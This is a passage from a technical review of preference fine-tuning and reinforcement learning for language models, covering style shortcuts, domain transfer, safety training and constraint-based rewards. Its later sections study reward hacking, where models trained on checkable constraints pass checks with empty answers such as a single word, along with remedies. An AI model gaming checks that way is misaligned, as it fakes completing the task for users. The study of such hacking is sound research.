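The quality of the answers still matters in practice. The researchers built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Benchmark gains grew with the difference in rating up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. Preferred answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which is much weaker than the Tülu model, gave a smaller gain than the difference in rating predicted. Two datasets made the Tülu model worse. Both preferred the 72-billion-parameter model's answers, over those of the 32-billion model in one and the 14-billion model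 in the other. DPO lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers, and the researchers suspect that the Tülu model was unlearning good behaviour because even the rejected answers were better than its own.

Ai2 adopted the approach for *Olmo 3*. The Olmo team reports that training on contrasting pairs let the reasoning models solve more than they could after SFT and prepared them for reinforcement learning. For the non-reasoning models, the team added multi-turn conversations and the length control described earlier.

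### When the contrast is mostly style

The heading experiment also suggests a danger. If the larger model in a pair differs from the smaller one in formatting as well as quality, DPO may amplify the formatting. Curci and colleagues examined this in October 2026. Suppose the model that writes all the preferred answers shows some stylistic feature in a share $p_c$ of them, and the model that writes the rejected ones shows it in a share $p_r$. Someone who looks only at that feature can then guess the preferred answer with accuracy

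$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of answers and the smaller one in 30%, guessing from bullet points which answer is preferred is right 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not make this shortcut less accurate. With many models, one that uses bullet points often will sometimes write the preferred answer and sometimes the rejected one, so bullet points predict the preferred answer less well.

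The shortcuts in real pairs can be very strong. On GSM8K problems, a simple classifier distinguished between two models' responses using only 11 formatting features, such as bold text and the marker before the final answer. Its AUROC (50% is chance, 100% is perfect) was 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another.

Curci and colleagues took the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models, and kept the prompts but replaced the answers with those from a single pair of models. The original data raised the SFT model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the replacement data lowered it by an average of 0.14 points across five pairs. The original data also outperformed data from a Qwen3 pair in all six other models they trained, which had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters.

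Models trained on single pairs learned to tell preferred from rejected answers about 27 percentage points more accurately than models trained on the original data, but they scored worse on the benchmarks. That is what one would expect if they had learned to recognise the larger model's style.

Curci and colleagues also drew answers from nine models and ranked the models by their benchmark scores, without a judge. For Gemma 2 2B, the average gain rose from 0.8 points with single pairs to 2.0, compared with 3.8 for the original data. Three of the four models they tested improved in this way. Style is therefore a likely cause, but the evidence is indirect because they did not remove the stylistic differences and retrain.

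These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, preference data from a single pair of Qwen 2.5 models raised OLMo 2 7B's average from 50.0 to 55.0, slightly more than OLMo 2's original data did. Curci and colleagues trained a smaller OLMo model and did not test that pair. Qwen 2.5 3B's preferred answers were also shorter on average than the rejected ones (709 tokens against 777), while the larger model in Curci and colleagues' Qwen3 and Gemma pairs usually wrote the longer answer. The contrast between two answers can be enough to teach a model, but only if much of that contrast is in quality.

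### What broad training can cost

An average over benchmarks can hide losses. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, the Tülu 3 model's average over six safety tests fell from 93.2 to 87.3 after DPO on the original preference data. The model still refused openly harmful requests almost as often as before, but its score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its safety training) fell from 90.1 to 79.1. The researchers suspect the choice of prompts caused the decline, because the single-pair data used the same prompts and also tended to reduce safety.

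Training on human votes can have a worse effect. When Ivison and colleagues trained on the 2024 Chatbot Arena votes, the instruction-following score rose by 6.5 points, but the safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1 and the coding score from 45.1 to 37.7.

Another possible loss is the ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, studied this in 18 open models by blending the weights of each base model (the version before any instruction training) with those of its released instruction-tuned version:

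$$W_\lambda = W_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,(W_{\text{instruct}} - W_{\text{base}})$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the base model, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the instruction-tuned one. On 21 language tasks with examples in the prompt, the instruction-tuned version scored below the base model in nine of the 18 cases. The best score always came from a value of $\lambda$ below 1. For Llama 3 8B, the base model scored 59.4, the instruction-tuned model 58.3, and an equal blend of the two 61.9. However, the blend's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was nearly 16 points lower than the instruction-tuned model's.

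The trade-off was smaller for some recent models. Llama 3.3 70B gained 1.4 points on the tasks and lost less than 1 point on AlpacaEval 2. İrsoy and colleagues chose the best $\lambda$ on the same tasks they reported, which slightly inflates the blends' scores. Because the difference in weights includes changes from SFT, their results cannot show how much of the loss came from preference fine-tuning.

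### Existing skills or a manner that judges like

Broad training may raise benchmark scores by bringing out skills the model already had, as NVIDIA's researchers suggest, or mainly by teaching the model to write in a way that judges favour.

The gains on GSM8K and MATH support the first reading, because a program checks the final answer and ignores the writing style. The flat factuality scores also fit, since better use of existing ability would not add facts. So does the success of weak training answers, which are unlikely to have taught skills that their writers lacked. In the results from Zhang and colleagues, Gemma's Arena-Hard score fell while its academic average rose, which is also evidence against the idea that DPO only teaches models to please judges.

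But AlpacaEval 2 rose far more than any other benchmark in Tülu 3, and the heading experiment shows how readily DPO exaggerates a trait that has no value. Later training on constraints also erased more than half of the AlpacaEval 2 gain, while GSM8K fell by only about a point.

The two readings overlap in one important case, when a model shows its working, which is a way of writing but also helps the model reach the right answer. Some of the Qwen pairs contrasted an answer that worked through a problem with one that gave only the result. Similarly, Ivison and colleagues found that models trained with PPO reasoned step by step on maths problems far more often than those trained with DPO, and scored higher on reasoning.

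The evidence suggests that the program-checked gains come from skills the model already had. The manner of the answers probably accounts for a substantial part of the judged gains, though these scores can't show how much. A developer can test the first point by sampling 16 answers from the SFT model for each GSM8K problem that only the DPO model solved. If some of the 16 are correct on most of those problems, DPO has mainly made the model more reliable at something it could already do.

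## What training on one domain or behaviour does elsewhere

Broad preference data covers so many kinds of request that some of it usually resembles the benchmark. Training on a single domain, such as summaries of Reddit posts, gives a clearer test of transfer because researchers know exactly what they trained the model on. Researchers can also train for a single behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, but the usual worry then is that the model's other answers will get worse.

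### From Reddit summaries to news summaries

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model against a reward model. RLHF generalized better than SFT to unfamiliar inputs but made the model's outputs less varied.

Karouzos and colleagues extended the comparison to five preference methods. They started from the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B, which had no instruction training. The source domain, where training took place, was Reddit posts with human preferences between summaries. The target domain was news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. GPT-5-nano compared each model's summary with a reference written by a person. The generalization gap is the difference between the win rates in the two domains:

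$$\text{gap} = \text{win rate}_{\text{source}} - \text{win rate}_{\text{target}}$$

DPO, KTO and ORPO are offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset. KTO needs only single answers marked desirable or undesirable, and ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss. PPO and GRPO are online methods, which learn from answers the model generates during training. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

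These are the results for Llama when all the training used Reddit data. The preference methods all started from the SFT model.

| Training | Reddit | News | Gap | News score compared with SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 | −20.1 |
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 | – |
| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 | +22.0 |
| KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 | 30.0 | +15.0 |
| ORPO | 61.0 | 35.3 | 25.7 | −0.8 |
| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 | +23.6 |
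| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 | +22.7 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods specialize too much in the source domain and that GRPO, an online method, prevents this. They reason that an offline method keeps reinforcing whatever distinguishes the preferred answers in one fixed dataset, whereas an online method learns from answers that change as the model does.

The gaps support that conclusion much more than the news scores do. DPO's gap is about eight times GRPO's, yet their news scores differ by less than a point, and DPO, PPO and GRPO all improved on the SFT model's news score by about the same amount. DPO's gap is larger because it also raised the Reddit score by 30 points. Any method that improves both domains but improves the source domain more will widen the gap.

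The advantage of online methods also did not appear in Olmo, where ORPO, an offline method, raised the news score by 15.0 points over SFT. GRPO raised it by 3.8, PPO and DPO by 2.7 each, and KTO by 0.6. ORPO was the worst of these five methods for Llama. Karouzos and colleagues fixed the random seeds, so the scores can't be used to estimate how much results would vary between training runs.

### Small gaps and negative gaps

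A model can have a small gap between its Reddit and news scores even when both are low. After SFT and DPO on Reddit data, Olmo won 40.7% of comparisons on Reddit and 41.7% on news, a gap of −1.0 points. When the SFT data also included news summaries, the same DPO training produced win rates of 87.8% and 66.9%, a gap of 20.9 points. Choosing the model with the smaller gap would therefore mean choosing the one that scored 25 points lower on news.

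PPO's negative gap for Llama comes entirely from a loss on the source domain, Reddit. The news score rose by 23.6 points, but the Reddit score fell from 59.6 to 44.3, slightly below that of the untrained base model. If the Reddit score had stayed at 59.6, the gap would have been almost exactly zero. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the result partly to PPO's unstable training, which made the model forget some of what it had learned about Reddit summaries.

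A gap can also be negative before any training. The base Llama model had a gap of −6.8 on the question-answering task described next. The two win rates use different human references, and one set may be easier to beat, so equal win rates don't mean that a model is equally good in both domains.

### From engineering questions to cooking questions

For the question-answering task, Karouzos and colleagues trained on preferences from the Reddit forum AskEngineers and tested on AskCulinary, with users' preferred answers as references. The gaps were much smaller than for summaries, between −7.1 and 5.3 points for the five methods trained on engineering data alone. They describe helpfulness as largely unaffected by the change of domain, probably because readers value clear and direct answers on any subject.

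The results look less favourable when each model is compared with its SFT checkpoint. The first row below shows the SFT win rates, and the other rows show how many points each method added or removed.

| | Llama, engineering | Llama, cooking | Olmo, engineering | Olmo, cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT win rate | 60.7 | 60.1 | 61.3 | 64.4 |
| DPO | 0.0 | +1.4 | −1.1 | −6.8 |
| KTO | +0.3 | −1.1 | +1.4 | −5.8 |
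| ORPO | −6.6 | −1.7 | −8.0 | −16.3 |
| PPO | −5.6 | −2.0 | −0.3 | −6.2 |
| GRPO | −5.9 | +1.9 | +0.2 | −6.1 |

No method improved the engineering answers by more than 1.4 points, so there was hardly any gain to transfer. In Olmo, all five methods made the cooking answers worse by 6 to 16 points, although the resulting gaps were only 3 to 5 points. The limit of 128 tokens per answer could explain part of the loss if training made the answers longer.

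The judge may also have missed some of the difference between the domains. One user asked why recipes put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey. The Llama model trained with DPO on engineering data answered that the vegetables soak up fat and prevent smoke and fires, while models also trained on cooking answers mentioned stock and gravy. The judge tended to accept both styles as helpful.

Karouzos and colleagues gave the judge a second prompt, which cast it as a culinary expert and asked it to mark down engineering jargon. The win rate of the DPO model trained only on engineering data fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, while that of the DPO model whose SFT stage had included cooking answers rose from 58.8% to 60.9%, which reversed their order. This result is partly built into the new prompt, which penalises the style the first model had learned. Human judgments are needed to tell whether cooks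 mind that style. In a small human study, annotators with no required expertise agreed with the original judge on 62% to 80% of answers, about as often as they agreed with one another.

### Adding data from the target domain

The largest improvements came from training on the target domain itself. Karouzos and colleagues had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, summarize news articles. In each preference pair, its summary was the preferred answer and the original human summary was the rejected one. SFT on the synthetic summaries raised the smaller Llama model's win rate on news to 83.4%, while SFT followed by DPO on the pairs gave 78.5%. Training on a tenth of the data worked about as well.

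These scores are not evidence of transfer, because the training targeted the benchmark. The model was trained on news articles, and the preference pairs taught it to favour the teacher's summaries over human-written ones like the benchmark's references. On 200 of the synthetic pairs, the judge preferred the teacher's answer at least 96% of the time.

A control experiment showed that most of the benefit came from the new domain rather than the better teacher. When the same teacher summarised Reddit posts, DPO reached 62.9% on news, compared with 58.1% using the original human preferences. Having the teacher summarise news articles instead added another 15.6 points.

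The gains came with a loss of variety. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 articles and measured how much their meanings differed, on a scale where 0 means they were all alike. Llama scored 0.46 after SFT on Reddit data and 0.24 after DPO on the same domain. With the synthetic news data, SFT, DPO and KTO all scored 0.07, and ORPO scored 0.08. PPO and GRPO kept more variety, at 0.22 and 0.25.

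The summaries were also similar across articles. About 10% of those from the model trained on synthetic data followed one template, beginning "The article discusses" and then describing what the author argues or recommends. The teacher used this template about as often, but it appeared in only 0.2% of human summaries. A judge that sees one article at a time cannot notice the repetition, so it does not lower the win rate.

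A less direct approach is to train a reward model that transfers between domains. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* proposes using two losses, one to predict preferences in the source domain and one to make the model's internal representations of the source and target domains more alike. This relies on people wanting similar things in both domains. The turkey answers suggest that they may want the same clarity but a different kind of explanation.

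### Safety across kinds of harm

In a third test, Karouzos and colleagues trained on preferences about cybercrime requests and tested on requests involving violence and physical harm. They measured safety as the share of answers that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag. KTO applied directly to the base Olmo model raised that share from 35.9% to 74.5% on cybercrime and from 48.2% to 76.5% on violence, so much of the gain transferred. For Llama, GRPO with a reward model trained on cybercrime preferences reached only 43.9% on cybercrime and 39.5% on violence, so there was little gain to transfer.

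Training on a category could lower the score even in that category. After SFT on synthetic answers about violence, Olmo scored 95.6% in that category. Adding DPO on preferences from the same synthetic data lowered the score to 63.1%. KTO and ORPO did not have this effect.

A moderation score measures only whether an answer is harmful, so a model that refused every request would score very well. Measuring how safety training affects answers to ordinary requests requires a separate test.

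### Teaching a model to state its confidence

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied a narrower behaviour by asking models to follow each answer with a confidence score. Models trained with PPO or DPO gave high scores more often than their SFT versions did. One likely reason is that reward models gave the same answer a higher reward when its confidence score was high than when it was low, even if the answer was bad.

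The first remedy retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence after good answers and low confidence after bad ones. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output during PPO:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward for the answer with its confidence score removed, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent rewards, and $s$ is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. At a stated confidence of 0.9, the reward rises by 0.8 if the answer scores one point above the average and falls by 0.8 if it scores one point below. High confidence therefore increases the reward only when the answer is better than average.

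Both remedies worked. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the average difference between Llama 3 8B's stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.17 after ordinary PPO, 0.12 with the retrained reward model and 0.05 with the adjusted reward. Accuracy stayed between 76% and 77%. Leng and colleagues then checked two general benchmarks:

| Training | MT-Bench, Llama | Arena-Hard, Llama | MT-Bench, Mistral | Arena-Hard, Mistral |
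|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.34 | 10.0 | 7.65 | 9.2 |
| Ordinary PPO | 8.00 | 14.6 | 7.84 | 10.5 |
| PPO with confidence prompts only | 7.81 | 13.4 | 7.83 | 11.7 |
| PPO with retrained reward model | 8.05 | 14.1 | 7.95 | 9.9 |
| PPO with adjusted reward | 7.87 | 13.7 | 7.92 | 11.4 |

Every model trained with PPO scored higher than its SFT version, but the gain did not come from learning calibrated confidence. Ordinary PPO, which used a general reward model and no calibration, produced most of it. The side effect of calibration is the difference between the calibrated models and the ordinary PPO model, which ranges from −0.9 to +0.9 points on Arena-Hard with no consistent direction. Leng and colleagues reasonably describe the models' abilities as preserved.

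However, the data cannot rule out a loss. With 500 prompts, scores near 14% have a standard error of about 1.6 points if every comparison is a win or a loss. If the two Llama models' results have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, the 95% interval for the effect of the retrained reward model is −3.6 to +2.6 points. Ordinary PPO had added 4.6 points, so the calibration could have removed most of that gain without causing a statistically significant drop in the score.

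The third row of the table shows a control that adds the request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts but keeps the ordinary reward model. Llama's scores fell slightly. Leng and colleagues suspect that repeating one system prompt made the training data less varied, and they found that MT-Bench scores tended to fall further as they repeated it more often. Such a loss would come from how the developers built the prompts, not from the behaviour they were teaching.

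### Safety training and ordinary requests

Safety training had a measurable downside in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first removed the existing safety training from four small chat models of one to two billion parameters by fine-tuning them on harmful answers. They then wrote attacks aimed at each model's weaknesses, scored its responses with automatic classifiers, and trained it on the resulting preferences. The training objective gave safety a weight of 0.99 and helpfulness a weight of 0.01.

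This training improved the models' safety on attack prompts by 41.2% on average and raised their average score on four standard benchmarks by 2.56%. Their helpfulness on harmless prompts, as measured by an automatic scorer, fell by 4.1%. Models trained on a much larger set of human safety preferences lost a similar amount of helpfulness, 4.8%.

The last two results are compatible because they measure different things. The four benchmarks test knowledge, common sense and the ability to predict the end of a passage, but they don't require the model to write a useful reply. The harmless prompts do, so they are closer to a general instruction benchmark, although there were only 150 of them, of which 50 were ordinary instructions. A developer who reported only the four benchmarks could claim that safety training had improved general ability, even though users were getting slightly less helpful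 answers.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) trained an older seven-billion-parameter Llama model on a mix of safety and general preferences, using PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. They then tested it on AlpacaEval's prompts and two other unfamiliar sets of harmless requests. A larger Llama model judged qualities such as factual accuracy and conciseness separately. An answer counted as a success if it was judged at least as good as the reference, so the results are not comparable with ordinary win rates.

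SFT and the preference methods had similar factual accuracy on prompts like those in training. On unfamiliar prompts, DPO and KTO did best and SFT did worst. This broadly agrees with what Kirk and colleagues found for RLHF, and the advantage appeared in both accuracy and overall preference. ORPO's safety score, however, dropped sharply on unfamiliar prompts.

The model improved over SFT, but the safety preferences may not have caused the gain, because the training data also contained general instructions. To separate the two effects, Janiak and colleagues would have needed to train another model on the general preferences alone. If that model had gained more on AlpacaEval's prompts than the one trained on the mixture, it would mean that the safety data had reduced the gain, which the comparison with SFT could not show.

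### Testing for the absence of a loss

To claim that narrow training did no harm, a developer first decides how large a loss would matter, then checks whether the confidence interval excludes a loss of that size. The significance test used to claim a gain is not enough, because a benchmark with very few prompts would almost always show no significant difference.

If the two models are equally good and the developer compares them directly, with every verdict a win or a loss, Arena-Hard's original 500 prompts give a 95% interval of about 4.4 points either side of the win rate. Narrowing that to 2 points either side takes about 2,400 prompts. With that many, a measured win rate of 49% would still be consistent with a loss of up to 3 points, so a developer who needs to reliably exclude a 2-point loss should plan for more prompts.

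## What training on checkable constraints does to answer quality

Training a model on constraints that a program can check, such as word limits, raises IFEval and IFBench scores much more than preference fine-tuning usually does, but it often makes answers worse in other ways. The method is a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which Lambert and colleagues introduced as the last stage of Tülu 3's training, after SFT and DPO.

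RLVR bases the reward only on whether an answer meets the constraint, not on whether anyone likes it. Nobody compares two answers, so RLVR is not preference fine-tuning, but it makes a useful contrast. Developers can also use the programs that check the constraints to build preference pairs for DPO.

### How a program gives the reward

Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks for a tiramisu recipe and requires that no word appear more than once. During training, the model writes 16 answers to each prompt. For this prompt, a short program splits each answer into words and gives a reward of 1 if no word repeats and 0 otherwise. If two of the 16 answers pass, the average reward is 0.125, and the training algorithm, GRPO, makes those two answers more likely and the other 14 less likely.

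A terse but usable recipe and the single word "Tiramisu" earn the same reward if both pass the check. The single word is also much easier to get right, so writing less may be the quickest way for the model to earn more reward.

Pyatkin and colleagues made their training prompts by adding constraints to requests from Tülu 3's SFT data. They took the constraints from IFEval and from the training set released with IFBench, and used a list of conflicts to exclude contradictory combinations. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with fewer, although IFEval's prompts contain at most three and IFBench's at most two.

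### Tülu 3 before and after

The table shows the effects of constraint training that started from the DPO version of the eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The middle column is for the final model that Ai2 released in 2024, which had a milder RLVR stage that also covered mathematics.

| Benchmark | After DPO | Released Tülu 3 | DPO, then constraint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 82.4 | 92.2 |
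| IFBench | 25.5 | 28.9 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 | 83.2 |
| MMLU | 68.7 | 68.2 | 66.4 |
| BBH | 68.7 | 69.0 | 68.9 |

The gain on IFBench is good evidence of transfer to unfamiliar constraints. Accuracy on the benchmark's word-level constraints, for example, rose from 7.0% to 48.1%.

Pyatkin and colleagues say that the training slightly harmed results on AlpacaEval 2 and similar tests. That understates a fall of 12.2 points, which nearly halved the odds of the judge preferring the model's answer. Scores on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning changed much less, so the model seems to have kept most of its abilities while writing less appealing answers. AlpacaEval's instructions rarely include constraints like those in IFBench, which suggests that the model carried habits from constraint training into ordinary requests.

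The same training on the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B produced an IFBench score of 53.7 and an AlpacaEval 2 score of 1.1. A model can therefore do well on unfamiliar constraints even when a judge almost never prefers its answers. The low AlpacaEval 2 score is not evidence that training made the answers worse, because the base model had never learned to chat.

A larger model also scored lower on a judged benchmark after this training. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on checkable constraints after SFT. Its IFEval score rose from 84.0 to 89.4, but its Arena-Hard scores fell from 71.0 to 63.8 on hard prompts and from 51.6 to 42.5 on creative writing. Their own method, which rewrites vague requests as specific scenarios and has a model judge grade answers against criteria written for each scenario, had the opposite effect. It raised the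 two Arena-Hard scores to 76.5 and 58.9 and lowered IFEval to 82.3.

### Preference pairs built from the same checks

Pyatkin and colleagues also tested whether DPO could teach the same skill. Five models answered prompts with up to five constraints each, and programs checked the answers. Each preference pair contained one answer that met every constraint and one that broke at least one. The researchers then trained Tülu 3 checkpoints on the same 31,751 prompts, using either DPO on these pairs or reinforcement learning with rewards from the programs.

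| Starting checkpoint | Benchmark | Before | DPO on checked pairs | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | IFEval | 72.8 | 76.9 | 85.8 |
| SFT | IFBench | 20.7 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| DPO | IFEval | 81.1 | 79.7 | 89.7 |
| DPO | IFBench | 25.5 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

Reinforcement learning scored higher in all four comparisons, by about 9 or 10 points on IFEval. The evidence is weaker on IFBench. When training started from the DPO checkpoint, its lead there was 1.3 points, or about four of the 300 prompts, which could easily be noise.

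The model may have learned less from DPO because a preference pair requires at least one of the five models to succeed on the prompt. Even the best of them, Qwen 72B, met every constraint on only 26% of the prompts. Of the cases that the models got completely right, 54% had a single constraint and 2% had five. The pairs therefore covered mostly easy cases, whereas reinforcement learning needs no example answer and can use any prompt on which the model sometimes succeeds.

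The comparison does not include AlpacaEval, so it does not show whether DPO on checked pairs also lowers answer quality. DPO might lower it less, because the preferred answers came from ordinary models that had not learned shortcuts. But the pairs are also chosen without regard to quality, so a thin answer that meets every constraint can be preferred to a good one that misses a word limit.

Using a model judge alongside the programs can address this. *STAIF* (2026) summarises *reinforcement learning from checklist feedback* as a method that derives criteria from each instruction and combines scores from a model judge and from programs. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares DPO on pairs chosen this way with DPO on pairs chosen by general reward models. The starting model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, averaged 77.3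 on IFEval's four measures and 78.1 on InfoBench, which splits each instruction into simple requirements for a judge to check. Training on checklist pairs raised these scores to 78.6 and 84.1. Training on pairs from two general reward models raised InfoBench to 82.0 and 83.5 but lowered IFEval to 76.0. The IFEval differences are small, but they suggest that preference fine-tuning can improve both kinds of score if the labels take constraints into account.

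### Constraint satisfaction and response quality

AlpacaEval and IFBench use different prompts, so comparing their scores cannot show how meeting a constraint affects an answer's quality. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured constraint compliance and quality on the same IFBench answers. A program checked whether each answer met its constraints, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10 how well the answer served the request, ignoring the constraints.

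The experiments covered Tülu 3 8B after DPO and two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each trained with reasoning on and off. Across these five settings, constraint training raised average constraint satisfaction from 27.0% to 44.9%. Average response quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0, with a drop in every setting.

In one example, a user asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. Before training, the model defined all four but did not follow the format, and the judge gave the answer a 5. After training, it listed the four words with the right markers but no definitions. That answer passed the check, but the judge gave it a 1.

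Another user asked what a Python function did and wanted no word repeated more than five times. The untrained model gave a sound explanation and scored 7, while the trained model answered "config" and scored 1. Both answers met the constraint, so in this case training made the answer worse without improving compliance.

Quality fell by an average of 1.26 points even when the answers passed the constraint checks both before and after training, and by 2.05 points when only the trained model's answer passed. Meeting additional constraints therefore doesn't explain the whole loss. The loss was largest for word-level constraints, where constraint satisfaction also improved most.

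### The released Olmo 3 models

Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern in models that Ai2 had already released. In all three pairs of Olmo 3 checkpoints they compared, the RLVR checkpoint met more constraints than the DPO checkpoint, but its answers got lower quality ratings. *Olmo 3* gives scores on other benchmarks for both stages. The Think models reason before they answer, and the Instruct models do not.

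| Model | IFBench, DPO → RLVR | AlpacaEval 2, DPO → RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 28.3 → 41.6 | 50.6 → 52.1 |
| Think 32B | 34.4 → 47.6 | 78.6 → 74.2 |
| Think 32B, longer training | 34.4 → 68.1 | 78.6 → 69.1 |
| Instruct 7B | 29.3 → 32.3 | 43.3 → 40.9 |
| Instruct 32B | 36.3 → 39.7 | 69.7 → 59.8 |

The longer run of Think 32B lasted 2,300 steps instead of 750. It raised the model's IFBench score by 20 points and lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score by another 5, to 69.1. The model had scored the same after SFT, so reinforcement learning had erased the whole gain from preference fine-tuning on AlpacaEval 2.

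Constraint training may not be the only cause of the drop in AlpacaEval scores, because the same stage also trained the models on mathematics, programming and chat. Instruct 32B lost 10 points on AlpacaEval 2 while gaining little on IFBench, so something else probably contributed. The Olmo team isolated the constraints better in a smaller experiment, training a seven-billion-parameter SFT model on constraints alone. Its AlpacaEval score fell as its IFEval score rose. The same model trained on the full mix, in which a model judge scored the chat answers, reached a similar IFEval score and kept a high AlpacaEval score.

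The earlier DPO stage had the opposite effect on the Think models' scores. AlpacaEval 2 rose from 43.9 to 50.6 for the smaller model and from 69.1 to 78.6 for the larger one, while IFBench fell from 30.0 to 28.3 and from 37.0 to 34.4. The IFBench losses amount to only five and eight prompts, but there is no sign that the AlpacaEval 2 gains transferred to unfamiliar constraints. In the Instruct models, DPO raised both scores.

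### Adding answer quality to the reward

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to restore quality by adding a preference signal. If $V$ is the program's reward and $S$ is the score from a general reward model, the final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. In the tiramisu example, a good recipe that repeats no word earns 2, the bare word "Tiramisu" probably earns 0.5, and a recipe that repeats a word earns 0, however good it is.

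After 1,100 steps, the model scored 86.1 on IFEval, 30 on IFBench and 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2. It recovered 10.3 of the 12.2 points that training on constraints alone had lost on AlpacaEval 2, but kept only about 4.5 of the 19.1 points that such training had gained on IFBench. Shorter training may explain some of that difference, since the team's runs often lasted about 2,000 steps. The recovery on AlpacaEval 2 is also weaker evidence of quality than it looks, because a reward model trained on preferences may reward some of the same features as the AlpacaEval judge.

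*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule, rewarding an answer only if it passes the constraint checks and a model judges that it fulfils the purpose of the request. This blocks shortcuts such as writing the placeholder word "title" in double angle brackets when the request was for a blog title in that format.

To measure such shortcuts, Guo and colleagues wrote trap prompts, kept them out of training, and counted the answers that matched known tricks. The purpose check lowered the share of such answers from 14.5% to 7.6%. In the four models they trained, IFEval scores rose by 2 to 11 points and MT-Bench scores by 0.03 to 0.18. Since MT-Bench distinguishes poorly between similar models, the MT-Bench gains are only weak evidence that quality held up.

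Training on constraints can even raise a judged score. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used programs to check length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model to check requirements such as style and content. Training the Tülu 3 SFT model this way raised its IFEval score from 68.4 to 84.5 and its AlpacaEval 2 score from 7.9 to 22.0. For a distilled version of DeepSeek R1, IFEval rose from 59.9 to 75.6, but AlpacaEval 2 fell slightly, from 16.6 to 15.5.

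These results are compatible with the losses in Tülu 3. Peng and colleagues started from the SFT checkpoint, which scored low on AlpacaEval 2, whereas the released Tülu 3 scored 39.9 in their set-up. Their reward also covered more of what makes an answer good. When they removed the reasoning model and kept only the programs, even the IFEval score reached just 74.7, though programs could not check most of the constraints in their data.

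### A correction without a judge

Yoon and colleagues wanted to protect quality without running a judge during training. They began with Bayes' rule. For a request $x$, a constraint $c$ and an answer $y$,

$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid y, x)\; p(y \mid x)$$

The first factor on the right is the probability that the answer meets the constraint, which the program measures. The second is how likely the answer is as a reply to the request alone, which the ordinary reward doesn't include. For example, "Config" is a very unlikely reply to someone who wants a function explained.

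A frozen copy of the starting model can estimate the second factor through the average log-probability of the answer's tokens:

$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Simply rewarding a high $\ell$ fails, because repetitive text is very predictable. The method, CALIF, instead rewards answers whose $\ell$ falls within a range:

1. Before training, the starting model answers the request once with the constraint and once without it.
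2. The frozen model scores both answers as replies to the request alone. The score of the constrained answer, $\ell_0$, is the lower limit, and that of the unconstrained answer, $\ell_1$, is the upper limit.
3. During training, programs compute the share of constraints that each new answer meets, $V$, and the frozen model computes its $\ell$.
4. If $\ell$ is below $\ell_0$, the reward is $V$. If $\ell$ is between the limits and $V$ is above zero, the reward is $V + 0.1$. If $\ell$ is above $\ell_1$, the reward is zero.

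Suppose the limits are −1.5 and −0.7 and three answers all meet their constraint. A one-word answer at −5 gets a reward of 1, a proper answer at −1 gets 1.1, and a repetitive answer at −0.4 gets 0. The 0.1 bonus is small, but GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the bonus can determine which of the answers that meet the constraint is favored. If the lower limit exceeds the upper one, the method gives no bonus and applies only the upper limit.

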